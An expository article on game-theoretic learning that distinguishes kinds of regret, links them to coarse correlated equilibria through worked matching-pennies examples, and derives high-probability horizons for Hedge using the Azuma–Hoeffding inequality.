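# Expected and high-probability regret guarantees for learning in games, and the extra rounds that concentration takes

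## Repeated games, regret and where the randomness comes from

In the theory of learning in games, the same players play a game repeatedly and adjust their actions based on what they have earned. The standard measure of how well a player learns is its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round, given the other players' actual actions. Simple rules keep a player's regret small whatever the others do, and when every player has small regret, the record of play is close to a form of equilibrium.

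Such rules have to randomise, so two plays of the same game by the same players can end with different regret. An *expected* bound limits the average regret over the random choices. A *high-probability* bound limits the regret of one complete play, with a stated chance of failure. In both kinds of bound, "regret" needs checking, because the literature uses the word for at least four quantities.

### A game and its rounds

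In matching pennies, one of the smallest games in which there is anything to learn, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and player 2 gets the reverse. If player 1 always shows heads, player 2 can get 1 every round by showing tails, so it helps to be unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* gives the probability that a player chooses each action in a round. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 gets pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average.

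The general case has n players with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. A *run* is one complete play of T rounds, and T is the *horizon*. A round goes like this:

1. Each player settles on a mixed strategy, using what it has learned so far.
2. Each player draws an action from its mixed strategy, independently of the others.
3. The players collect their payoffs and receive some feedback.

Randomness enters at the second step, and every good rule needs it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short argument. If a player's rule is deterministic, an opponent can predict the next action and set its payoff to 0 and every other action's payoff to 1. The player then earns nothing in T rounds. But the player took at least one action in no more than half the rounds, and playing that action in every round would have earned at least T/2. Even the rule of taking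 whichever action has the best record so far fails in this way.

### Four quantities called regret

For one player, uₜ(a) is the reward that action a would have given in round t against the actions the other players drew, and ūₜ(a) is its average reward against their mixed strategies in that round. The player's own mixed strategy is pₜ, the action it drew is Aₜ, and pₜ·ūₜ is the average of ūₜ(a) when a is drawn from pₜ. E denotes the average over all possible runs.

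Mixed-strategy regret = maxₐ Σₜ ūₜ(a) − Σₜ pₜ·ūₜ

Realised regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ)

Expected regret = E[ maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ) ]

Pseudo-regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ) ]

Here is a run of six rounds of matching pennies in which player 2 shows heads with probability 0.6 throughout.

| Round | Player 1's chance of heads | Player 2's chance of heads | Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | Player 1's payoff |
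|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | heads | heads | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0.6 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.6 | tails | heads | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0.6 | heads | heads | 1 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 0.6 | heads | tails | 0 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 0.6 | tails | heads | 0 |

Player 2 showed heads four times, so always showing heads would have earned player 1 a total of 4. Player 1 earned 2, so its realised regret is 2.

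Regret is smaller when computed from the mixed strategies. Against a 60 per cent chance of heads, always showing heads has an expected total payoff of 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. Player 1's own strategy has an expected payoff of 0.4 + 0.2p in a round where it shows heads with probability p. The six values of p add up to 3.8, so its expected total is 2.4 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 3.16. Mixed-strategy regret is therefore 3.6 − 3.16 = 0.44, and most of the realised regret of 2 is bad luck.

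With the same probabilities and the same coins from player 2, player 1 could also have been lucky and matched in all six rounds, which had a chance of about 0.7 per cent. It would then have earned 6, for a realised regret of −2, but its mixed-strategy regret would still have been 0.44.

Expected regret and pseudo-regret are both averages over runs, so neither can be computed from a single run. They differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Expected regret compares the learner with the best action in hindsight for each run, while pseudo-regret uses the same comparison action for all runs. Pseudo-regret is therefore never larger than expected regret, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

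The difference can account for all of the regret. Suppose both players toss fair coins for six rounds. Each action has an expected total payoff of 3, so mixed-strategy regret and pseudo-regret are both 0. But player 2's six tosses seldom split evenly, and the more frequent side comes up 3.94 times on average, so player 1's expected regret is 0.94. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, works out a larger version in which a separate fair coin sets the payoff of each of m actions in every round. Every player earns T/2 on average over T rounds, but expected regret is about √(T ln m / 2). With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107. Seldin prefers pseudo-regret for problems of this kind. That is reasonable, because no player could match a benchmark that picks the luckiest of m coins after the fact.

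### The Hedge rule

Player 1's probabilities in the table come from starting with equal weights on heads and tails and doubling a side's weight each time that side would have earned 1. This is an instance of *Hedge*, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, which Hartline traces to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and Freund and Schapire in 1997. Let Uₜ(a) = u₁(a) + … + uₜ(a) be the total that action a would have earned up to round t. Hedge gives each action a weight of exp(η Uₜ(a)), and the probabilities for round t + 1 are those weights divided by their sum. The number η > 0 is the *learning rate*. Doubling corresponds to η = ln 2, about 0.69.

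For every sequence of payoff vectors with entries between 0 and 1, Hedge satisfies

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ pₜ·uₜ ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8,

and the choice η = √(8 ln m / T) turns the right-hand side into √(T ln m / 2). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove it by following the sum of the weights, Wₜ, which starts at W₀ = m:

- The final sum is at least as large as the best action's own weight, so ln(W_T/W₀) ≥ η maxₐ U_T(a) − ln m.
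- In a single round the sum grows by the factor Σₐ pₜ(a) exp(η uₜ(a)). By an inequality of Hoeffding's, the logarithm of that factor is at most η pₜ·uₜ + η²/8.
- Adding up the rounds gives ln(W_T/W₀) ≤ η Σₜ pₜ·uₜ + η²T/8. Put the two bounds on ln(W_T/W₀) together, divide by η, and the guarantee follows.

The argument involves no randomness, so it needs no assumption about where the payoffs come from. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The bound is also close to the best possible, because no randomised rule can improve on √(T ln m / 2) by a constant factor once T and m are large (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi).

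The left-hand side uses the player's probabilities pₜ, not the actions it drew. In the six-round run, player 1's probabilities were worth 2.87 against the coins that player 2 showed, which is 1.13 less than the 4 from always showing heads. With η = ln 2, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 1.52. The realised regret of 2 can exceed this because Hedge's guarantee doesn't cover the luck of the player's own draws. The guarantee holds for any payoff vectors, so if a player feeds Hedge the averages ūₜ in place of uₜ, the same inequality bounds mixed-strategy regret.

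The best learning rate depends on the horizon T. A player who does not know T can restart Hedge over stretches of doubling length, but this makes the regret bound 3.41 times as large. Letting the rate fall over time increases the bound less. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, shows that a rate of √(4 ln m / t) in round t gives a bound of √(T ln m) for every T at once, which is √2 times the tuned bound.

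### What players observe, and whom they face

Hedge needs *full-information feedback*, meaning that the player learns the payoff every action would have had. Seldin's example is an investor who sees the next day's prices of all stocks, not only those in the portfolio. Under *bandit feedback*, a player learns only the payoff of the action it took, like a doctor who sees how a patient responds to the treatment given but not how the patient would have responded to another. A bandit player has to estimate the missing payoffs, as Hedge's bandit variant Exp3 does, and it has to keep trying actions that look poor to get data for those estimates.

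Full-information feedback comes in two versions, which differ in where the randomness enters. In one, players see their payoffs against the actions the others drew, so the draws in round 1 affect the mixed strategies in round 2 and every later round. In the other, players see their exact expected payoffs against the others' mixed strategies. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) assumes exact feedback, as does much of the work on fast learning in games. If all players use Hedge with exact feedback, the draws don't influence the mixed strategies, so the strategies follow the same path in every run. Mixed-strategy regret is then a single number, equal to pseudo-regret, and only the drawn actions and realised regret vary from run to run.

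The kind of opponent matters as much as the kind of feedback. An *oblivious* opponent fixes its whole sequence of actions before the first round, while a *reactive* one (also called "adaptive" or "non-oblivious") chooses each action based on what the player has done so far. The weather is oblivious, and so is a speech signal to be encoded. Opponents in a game are reactive because they are learning too.

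Hedge's guarantee still holds when opponents react to the player's past actions, because it holds for every sequence of payoffs, including one that an opponent chooses during play. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi extend this to any rule whose probabilities depend only on the opponents' past actions and not on the player's own draws. Any guarantee such a rule has against oblivious opponents also holds against reactive ones. Pseudo-regret equals expected regret against a fixed sequence of actions, but Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi argue that it has no natural interpretation against an opponent who reacts.

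Opponents' reactions also make regret harder to interpret. Regret compares a player's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned against the actions the others took, but the others would have acted differently if the player had stuck to that action. For example, if player 2 also uses the doubling rule, a player 1 who shows heads six times in a row earns about 1.2 on average, because player 2 soon moves to tails. This is true however well heads would have scored against player 2's actions in some other run. Small regret therefore does not mean that a player did as well as it could have against opponents who learn. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi observe that equilibrium has the same limitation, since a player in equilibrium has no reason to change provided that the others do not respond to the change.

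### Three kinds of equilibrium

Imagine a referee who draws a joint action s, one action for each player, from a distribution μ that everybody knows. The distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) if no player gains by announcing, before the draw, that it will take some fixed action k regardless. In an ε-CCE such a commitment gains at most ε per round:

E[uᵢ(s)] ≥ E[uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ)] − ε for every player i and every action k,

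where s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. The smallest ε that works is the *gap* of the distribution.

A *correlated equilibrium*, which Aumann introduced in 1974, has to withstand more. The referee tells each player its own part of s in private, and the player may then deviate. For every player i and every pair of actions j and k,

Σ μ(s) [uᵢ(k, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0, summing over the joint actions s in which player i's part is j.

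Rock-paper-scissors has a CCE that is not a correlated equilibrium. Let the payoff be 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and let the referee choose evenly among the six outcomes that are not ties. This is a CCE because following the referee and committing to any one action in advance both have an expected payoff of 1/2. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent is equally likely to have paper or scissors. Switching to scissors then raises the expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. With only two actions per player, as in matching pennies, the two notions coincide, because committing to heads changes a player's action only when the referee says tails, and so has the same effect as switching to heads on hearing "tails".

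A *Nash equilibrium* is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, so μ is a set of mixed strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. In two-player zero-sum games, the *exploitability gap* measures the distance from Nash equilibrium. It is the sum of what the two players could each gain by best responding to the other's current mixed strategy, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies counts as zero-sum because its payoffs always add up to 1. In round 2 of the table, player 1 could gain 0.07 and player 2 could gain 0.20, so the gap is 0.27.

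### Hannan, Foster and Vohra, Hart and Mas-Colell

James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can make its average regret vanish whatever the opponent does. The player adds random noise to the record of the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to the result. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), Hannan recalled working as an army weather forecaster in India and China during the Second World War and making forecasts by looking up past days with similar conditions. Few people read the 1957 paper closely, and computer scientists arrived at much the same ideas in the 1990s. The property of vanishing average regret is now called Hannan consistency.

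Foster and Vohra (1997) later made the link to correlated equilibrium in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. They considered two players who forecast each other's actions and best respond to the forecasts. If the forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning for example that events forecast at 30 per cent happen about 30 per cent of the time, the frequencies of the players' joint actions can converge only to correlated equilibria.

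Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, removed the forecasts. Their rule, *regret matching*, starts from the player's last action j. For every other action k, the player computes how much more it would have earned on average had it played k each time it played j. It switches to k with probability proportional to that amount, if positive, and otherwise repeats j. When all players do this, the empirical distribution of play (how often each joint action has occurred) converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. In a simpler version from the same paper, the player picks each action with probability proportional to its positive regret, regardless of its last action. This is what most people now mean by regret matching, and its variants have been central to the programs that beat professionals at poker. Anagnostides,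 Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, give a √(mT) bound on its mixed-strategy regret. That is weaker than Hedge's bound when m is large, but regret matching has no learning rate to tune.

The theorem's probability-one guarantee applies to a single run rather than an average, but it describes only the limit. For any ε there is a round after which play stays within ε of the equilibrium set, and that round depends on the run. For a variant of the rule that is harder to compute, Hart and Mas-Colell state that expected regret per round is of order 1/√t, and that the probability of play being outside the set of correlated ε-equilibria at any time after round T is at most c·exp(−cT). The constant c depends on ε, and they do not give its value, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how many rounds a run needs.

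## What each kind of guarantee says about a single run

A short calculation turns a bound on regret into a statement about equilibrium. A bound on mixed-strategy or realised regret leads to a conclusion about the run the players have just finished, but a bound on pseudo-regret does not.

### Three equivalences

Pick one of the T rounds of a run at random, with equal chances. There are two ways to get a joint action from it. Each player can draw afresh from the mixed strategy it had in that round, or one can look up the actions that the players took. Fresh draws follow the *averaged product distribution*

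(1/T) Σₜ pₜ¹ × … × pₜⁿ,

where pₜⁱ is player i's mixed strategy in round t. Looked-up actions follow the empirical distribution of play. If the run is also picked at random, looked-up actions follow the *run-averaged distribution*, which is the average of the empirical distributions of all possible runs.

Each of these distributions is an ε-CCE exactly when one particular kind of regret is at most εT for every player:

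| Regret that is at most εT for every player | Distribution that is an ε-CCE |
|---|---|
| Mixed-strategy regret | Averaged product distribution of that run |
| Realised regret | Empirical distribution of play in that run |
| Pseudo-regret | Run-averaged distribution |

For the averaged product distribution, suppose a player follows its own draw. Its expected payoff is pₜ·ūₜ if the round is t, which comes to (1/T) Σₜ pₜ·ūₜ over a random round. If it commits to action k instead, the others still draw from their mixed strategies, so it gets (1/T) Σₜ ūₜ(k). The most it can gain by committing is therefore

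maxₖ (1/T) Σₜ ūₜ(k) − (1/T) Σₜ pₜ·ūₜ = (mixed-strategy regret) / T.

The distribution is an ε-CCE if every player's regret is at most εT. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria* (2023) calls this result folklore and states it for any number of players.

The proof for the empirical distribution is the same, with drawn actions in place of probabilities. A player who follows recommendations from this distribution gets (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ) on average, and one who commits to k gets (1/T) Σₜ uₜ(k). The largest gain from committing is therefore realised regret divided by T. Hartline gives this argument for ε = 0. Because regret and the CCE condition correspond exactly, the set of CCE is also called the "Hannan set", as *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) mentions.

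Under the run-averaged distribution, following the recommendation gives a player expected utility E[Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ)]/T, and committing to action k gives E[Σₜ uₜ(k)]/T. The player has to choose k without knowing which run it is in, so the maximum over k comes after the average over runs. The largest gain from committing is therefore pseudo-regret divided by T. Expected regret is never smaller than pseudo-regret, so a bound of εT on every player's expected regret also makes the run-averaged distribution an ε-CCE.

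In all three cases, the distribution's gap equals the largest regret of any player divided by T. The proofs make no assumptions about how the players choose their strategies.

In the six-round run of matching pennies, the first two gaps differ by about a factor of two. Player 1's mixed-strategy regret was 0.44. Player 2's was 0.96, because always showing tails was worth 3.8 against player 1's probabilities, while player 2's own strategy was worth 2.84. The averaged product distribution therefore has a gap of 0.96/6 = 0.16. Realised regret was 2 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, so the empirical distribution has a gap of 2/6 = 0.33.

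In long runs these two gaps converge, because the randomness in the draws averages out. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), which studies how to earn the most against a no-regret learner, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's realised regret is at most its mixed-strategy regret plus a multiple of √(T log(m/δ)). Per round, that extra term shrinks like 1/√T. Pseudo-regret does not bound the regret of an individual run in this way, however long the run is.

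### Papers use the same name for different distributions

The phrase "empirical distribution of play" often means the averaged product distribution. Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, studied Optimistic Hedge, a version of Hedge that gives extra weight to the latest payoffs. They proved that when all n players use it, each player's regret is at most a constant multiple of n log m log⁴ T. They compute this regret from mixed strategies, so their corollary that the "empirical distribution of play" is a CCE up to a gap of order n log m log⁴ T / T is correct for the averaged product distribution. The stated gap is too small for the distribution of the actions actually drawn, because drawing them adds sampling error.

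*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) also uses "empirical distribution" this way, but it has a separate symbol for the distribution of observed play and a separate result for it. In *Sampling Equilibria* (2022), the mismatch is reversed. Its players sample their actions, but the paper calls the average of the sampled joint actions "average mixed joint strategies". Clearer names for the averaged product distribution include "time-averaged history of play" in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) and "average correlated distribution of play" in the work of Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues on regret matching.

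The term "pseudo-regret" has the same problem. In *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026), "external pseudo-regret" is mixed-strategy regret, which can differ from run to run. The safest way to tell what a result covers is to check its formula. If the formula contains the players' probabilities and no average over runs, the result concerns the averaged product distribution of one run. If it contains the drawn actions, the result concerns the record of actions played. An E in front of the formula means that the result concerns an average over many runs.

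### Example A: one toss for the whole run

Suppose that in matching pennies each player tosses a fair coin before round 1 and then shows the resulting side in all T rounds. Every run then repeats one of the four joint actions, each equally likely. Each player's opponent never switches sides, so in every run the best fixed action would have earned T.

| Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | Player 1 earns | Player 1's regret | Player 2 earns | Player 2's regret |
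|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | T | 0 | 0 | T |
| heads | tails | 0 | T | T | 0 |
| tails | heads | 0 | T | T | 0 |
| tails | tails | T | 0 | 0 | T |

- In every run, one player wins all T rounds and has no regret. The other loses all T rounds and has regret T.
- Each player has regret 0 in two of the four runs and regret T in the other two, so each player's expected regret is T/2.
- For pseudo-regret, player 1 has to pick one side for all runs. Always showing heads earns T when player 2's coin is heads and 0 otherwise, so it earns T/2 on average, and so does always showing tails. Player 1's own average is also T/2. Its pseudo-regret is therefore 0, and the same goes for player 2.

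The run-averaged distribution puts probability 1/4 on each joint action. Two players tossing fresh coins in every round would produce the same distribution, and it is the Nash equilibrium of the game. Yet the gap in each run is 1, the largest possible with payoffs between 0 and 1.

Expected regret does reflect the problem here, since it exceeds pseudo-regret by T/2. When a fresh coin sets each payoff in every round, as in Seldin's example, the difference is only of order √T. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) gives a bound of order √T for payoffs that an adversary chooses, but only under an assumption of "controlled adaptivity", which limits how the payoffs may depend on the past. Some such assumption is necessary because a single toss can settle the payoffs of all T rounds, as in Example A, and the deviations then add up instead of averaging out.

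Real learning rules can also draw all their random noise before the first round, as in one version of Hannan's method, which Hartline calls Perturbed Follow the Leader. Hartline points out that the analysis of this version covers only payoff sequences fixed in advance. For games, he prefers a version that draws new noise every round.

### Example B: alternating sides

Now let T be even, and let player 1 show heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. Player 2 tosses a coin before round 1 to decide whether to show the same side as player 1 in every round or always the opposite side. Half of all runs therefore consist only of matches, and the other half only of mismatches. Any fixed action earns T/2 against an opponent who alternates.

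| Run | Player 1 earns | Player 1's regret | Player 2 earns | Player 2's regret | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | T | T/2 − T = −T/2 | 0 | T/2 − 0 = T/2 | 1/2 |
| Always mismatch | 0 | T/2 − 0 = T/2 | T | T/2 − T = −T/2 | 1/2 |

- Each player's expected regret is ½(−T/2) + ½(T/2) = 0. This is exact and holds for every even T.
- Pseudo-regret is also 0. Each fixed action earns T/2 in every run, and each player earns T/2 on average.
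- In every run the losing player has regret T/2, so the gap is 1/2.

With 10,000 rounds, one of the players has regret 5,000 in every run, while Hedge's bound for that horizon is 59. This cannot be detected from expected regret, however precisely it is measured. Computing regret from mixed strategies does not help either, because Player 2's coin toss counts as a mixed strategy only in round 1, and the gap of the averaged product distribution is within 1/(2T) of 1/2 in every run.

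A theorem in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) states that the averaged product distribution is an approximate CCE, with a gap of expected regret divided by T. The proof equates the payoff under this distribution with an average over runs, so it establishes the result for the run-averaged distribution. The result can fail for the averaged product distribution of a single run. In Example B, expected regret is 0 but the single-run gap is about 1/2.

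The players in Examples A and B ignore each other and learn nothing. An expected guarantee that holds against every opponent would exclude player 1's rule in both examples, because a player 1 who tosses once or alternates has expected regret T/2 against an opponent who always shows heads. The examples concern a more limited inference, from the average regret of a particular group of players to what happened in one of their runs. Reporting the mean regret over many simulations of a game invites readers to make that inference.

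### Regret can be negative

Player 1 has regret −T/2 when the coins always match because it changes sides at the right moments and so earns more than any fixed action would. Negative regret also occurs with real learning rules. *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of rules that, like Optimistic Hedge, use the last payoffs as a prediction of the next. It proves that in two-player games, which need not be zero-sum, if play stays away from Nash equilibria, both players' regrets are negative and keep falling in proportion to T. The run's averaged product distribution is then a CCE in which either player would earn strictly less by committing to any fixed action.

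We can infer little about a typical run from a small mean regret, because realised regret can be negative. If a quantity is never negative and averages r, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds r/δ in at most a fraction δ of runs. The inequality does not apply to realised regret, and large positive regret in half of the runs can cancel large negative regret in the other half.

Cancellation between players adds to the problem. The gap of a run depends on the player with the most regret, so the average gap over runs is

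E[ maxᵢ (realised regret of player i) ] / T.

Expected bounds limit each player's average regret over runs separately. If regrets were never negative, small expected regrets would guarantee a small average gap, because the average gap would be at most the sum of the players' expected regrets divided by T. In Example B, regrets can be negative, and the average gap is 1/2 even though every expected regret is 0. Daskalakis and colleagues similarly note that a small average regret across players within a run does not bound any one player's regret, because some players may have negative regret. In Example B, the two players' regrets add up to 0 in every run.

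A bound on the expected absolute value of regret avoids cancellation between positive and negative regret. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* shows that the players' mixed strategies approach an equilibrium, which keeps regret small in both directions, and bounds the expected absolute value of mixed-strategy regret by a term of order T^(2/3). By Markov's inequality, regret is at most ten times this bound in at least 90 per cent of runs.

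The problem also shows up in expected swap regret. Swap regret compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned under the best rule for replacing each of its actions with another. A rule may leave every action unchanged, so swap regret is never negative. In Example B, the losing player could have won every round by showing tails whenever it showed heads and vice versa. Its swap regret is T and the winner's is 0, so each player's expected swap regret is T/2.

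A high-probability bound on regret does imply a bound on expected regret. If realised regret is at most r ≥ 0 with probability 1 − δ, then expected regret is at most r + δT, because regret cannot exceed T. With δ = 1/T, the extra term is 1. *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (2017) therefore treats a high-probability bound as the strongest goal, followed by a bound on expected regret and then one on pseudo-regret.

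Even the term "no regret" can describe either individual runs or an average over runs. In *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013), a strategy has no external regret if its regret per round goes to zero with probability one, which is a condition on individual runs. Arora and colleagues define external regret as an expected value and require only that it grow more slowly than T. Play in Example B has no regret by their definition but fails the probability-one definition, because one player has regret T/2 in every run.

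### Average strategies in zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games permit a further conclusion from regret, about the players' average strategies. Let x̄ and ȳ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 took each of their actions. The best fixed action in hindsight is a best response to the opponent's shares. In matching pennies the two payoffs always add up to 1, so adding the two realised regrets and dividing by T gives

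(best payoff against ȳ) + (best payoff against x̄) − 1,

which is the exploitability gap of the pair (x̄, ȳ). This gap is never negative, so in a zero-sum game the two regrets can never add up to less than 0.

In Example B they add up to 0, and both players show heads half the time, so the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every run. The joint play is still far from equilibrium, because the players' actions are perfectly correlated and one player never wins. Saying that the players' average strategies reached equilibrium is therefore different from saying that the players did. This distinction is easy to miss in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020), which describes the product of the two players' average strategies as an approximate CCE. The paper does this for competitive games, which have zero-sum equivalents. The same step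 would fail in general games, because a CCE in which the players act independently is a Nash equilibrium, and small regret does not generally lead to one.

In Example A the regrets add up to T. Each run's average strategies are pure actions with an exploitability gap of 1, but averaged over runs, each player shows heads half the time. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, if both players' regret bounds hold with high probability, the average play of the run itself is close to a Nash equilibrium. If the bounds hold only in expectation, the expected average play is close to an equilibrium, which the book describes as a "similar but weaker" guarantee. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) also works with the expected average strategy, and its proof uses the distance from that strategy to the nearest equilibrium, which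 is 0 in Example A.

### Where an expected bound is enough

A player's expected payoff under the run-averaged distribution is the average of its payoffs in the individual runs, so expected bounds are enough for questions about average payoffs. The gap, however, is a maximum, so the gap of an average of distributions is at most the average of their gaps, and it can be much smaller, as Example B shows.

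A bound on expected regret is enough for a player who cares only about its average earnings. In a zero-sum game played for T rounds, a player whose expected regret is at most r earns on average at least T times the value of the game, minus r, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies this is T/2 − r. The proof in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* compares the player with the minimax strategy, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value of the game in every round. Since this strategy is the same in all runs, a bound on pseudo-regret is also enough.

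A platform that runs many separate games is in a similar position. Suppose it hosts 400 independent pairs of players who all behave as in Example A. Player 1 earns 0 or 1 per round in each pair, and the average over the 400 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The platform can count on player 1s to earn about 1/2 per round overall, so a fee on their winnings would bring in a steady income. But it could not truthfully tell a player who lost every round that their game had reached equilibrium.

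Total welfare is another quantity for which averages suffice, at least in *smooth* games. Let W(s) be the sum of all players' payoffs. A game is smooth with constants α and β if, for all joint actions s and s*,

Σᵢ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ α W(s*) − β W(s).

Take s* to be the joint action with the highest welfare. Each player's total payoff is at least what s*ᵢ would have earned, minus its regret. Adding this up over players and applying the smoothness condition in every round gives

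average W per round ≥ [ α W(s*) − (sum of regrets)/T ] / (1 + β).

Averaging over runs leaves the sum of the players' pseudo-regrets on the right-hand side, because s* does not depend on the run. Negative regrets only raise the bound. The textbook credits results of this kind to Blum and colleagues and to Roughgarden.

A bound on expected regret is also enough to prove facts about the game itself. The same textbook proves von Neumann's minimax theorem by letting a learner with small expected regret play against an opponent who best responds in every round. The lowest cost that the learner can guarantee is then at most the highest reward that the opponent can guarantee, plus expected regret divided by T. Neither guaranteed amount depends on the play, and the last term goes to zero as T grows, so the first amount is at most the second.

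To claim that particular players reached equilibrium, we need a bound on realised regret that holds for all of them at once in their run. If each of ten players has a bound that fails with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most 1 per cent. So with probability at least 99 per cent, the empirical distribution of play is an ε-CCE, where εT is the largest of the ten bounds. For a given ε, this guarantee takes more rounds than a guarantee on expected regret.

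## How many more rounds a high-probability guarantee needs

Suppose every player uses Hedge with full-information feedback on the actions the others drew. Hedge's guarantee covers the player's probabilities, not the actions it draws, so a high-probability bound on realised regret needs an extra term for the randomness of the draws. This term grows like √T, as Hedge's own bound does, so the high-probability guarantee takes a constant factor more rounds to reach the same average regret.

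A player can have this feedback without seeing the others' individual actions. In an electricity market, for example, a household that knows the total demand can work out what each of its choices would have cost that day. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026) use such aggregate information to evaluate every action's immediate loss in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, and they prove a high-probability regret bound for the resulting rule.

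### Learning and luck

Adding and subtracting Σₜ pₜ·uₜ splits realised regret into two parts:

maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(Aₜ) = [ maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ pₜ·uₜ ] + Σₜ [ pₜ·uₜ − uₜ(Aₜ) ]

The first bracket is the *Hedge term*, which is at most √(T ln m / 2) in every run. The rest is a sum of *surprises*, one per round. The surprise in round t, Dₜ = pₜ·uₜ − uₜ(Aₜ), is the player's expected payoff under its probabilities pₜ minus the payoff of the action Aₜ it played.

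In the six-round run of matching pennies, player 1's surprises were −1/2, 1/3, 1/2, −1/3, 1/5 and 2/3, which add up to 0.87. Adding the Hedge term of 1.13 gives the realised regret of 2.

A surprise averages zero given the earlier rounds and the others' draws in the current round, because the player draws Aₜ from pₜ independently of those draws and so has an average payoff of pₜ·uₜ. A sequence of random quantities that each average zero given the past is a sequence of *martingale differences*, which need not be independent. In the example, player 1's chance of heads in round 5 was 4/5 because of the coins player 2 had shown before, so the possible surprises in round 5 depended on earlier rounds, but their average was still zero.

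### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Sums of martingale differences concentrate about as well as sums of independent coin tosses. If each difference lies in an interval of length 1 whose position the past determines, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

P( D₁ + … + D_T ≥ x ) ≤ exp(−2x²/T).

Surprises meet the condition, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and so Dₜ lies between pₜ·uₜ − 1 and pₜ·uₜ. The proof has four steps:

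1. By Hoeffding's lemma, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also use for independent rewards, a random quantity that averages zero and lies in an interval of length 1 satisfies E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every λ > 0.
2. Apply the lemma to the last round, holding the earlier rounds fixed, then to the round before it, and so on. The result is E[exp(λ(D₁ + … + D_T))] ≤ exp(λ²T/8).
3. Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability: the chance that the sum reaches x is at most exp(λ²T/8 − λx).
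4. The best choice, λ = 4x/T, makes the exponent −2x²/T.

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives x = √(T ln(1/δ) / 2). Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

realised regret ≤ √(T ln m / 2) + √(T ln(1/δ) / 2).

With two actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the Hedge term is at most 59 and the allowance for luck is 122, for a total of 181. The two terms have the same form because both come from Hoeffding's lemma, so the allowance for a failure probability of 1/20 equals the Hedge term for 20 actions.

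The inequality is loose in short runs. Player 1 had a 0.7 per cent chance of matching in all six rounds, which would have made the surprises add up to −3.13. The inequality, applied to the surprises with their signs reversed, gives an upper bound of 3.8 per cent on the chance of a sum that low.

The argument about surprises works for any learning rule, including the one in Example A, where the players toss one coin for the whole run. After round 1, the past determines their actions, so every later surprise is zero. Their large regret comes entirely from the other part of the split, which only a rule such as Hedge keeps small in every run.

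### The horizon for a whole game

The empirical distribution of play is an ε-CCE when every player's realised regret is at most εT. Give each of the n players a failure probability of δ/n, so that all n bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving

√(T ln m / 2) + √(T ln(n/δ) / 2) ≤ εT

for T gives

T = (√(ln m) + √(ln(n/δ)))² / (2ε²).

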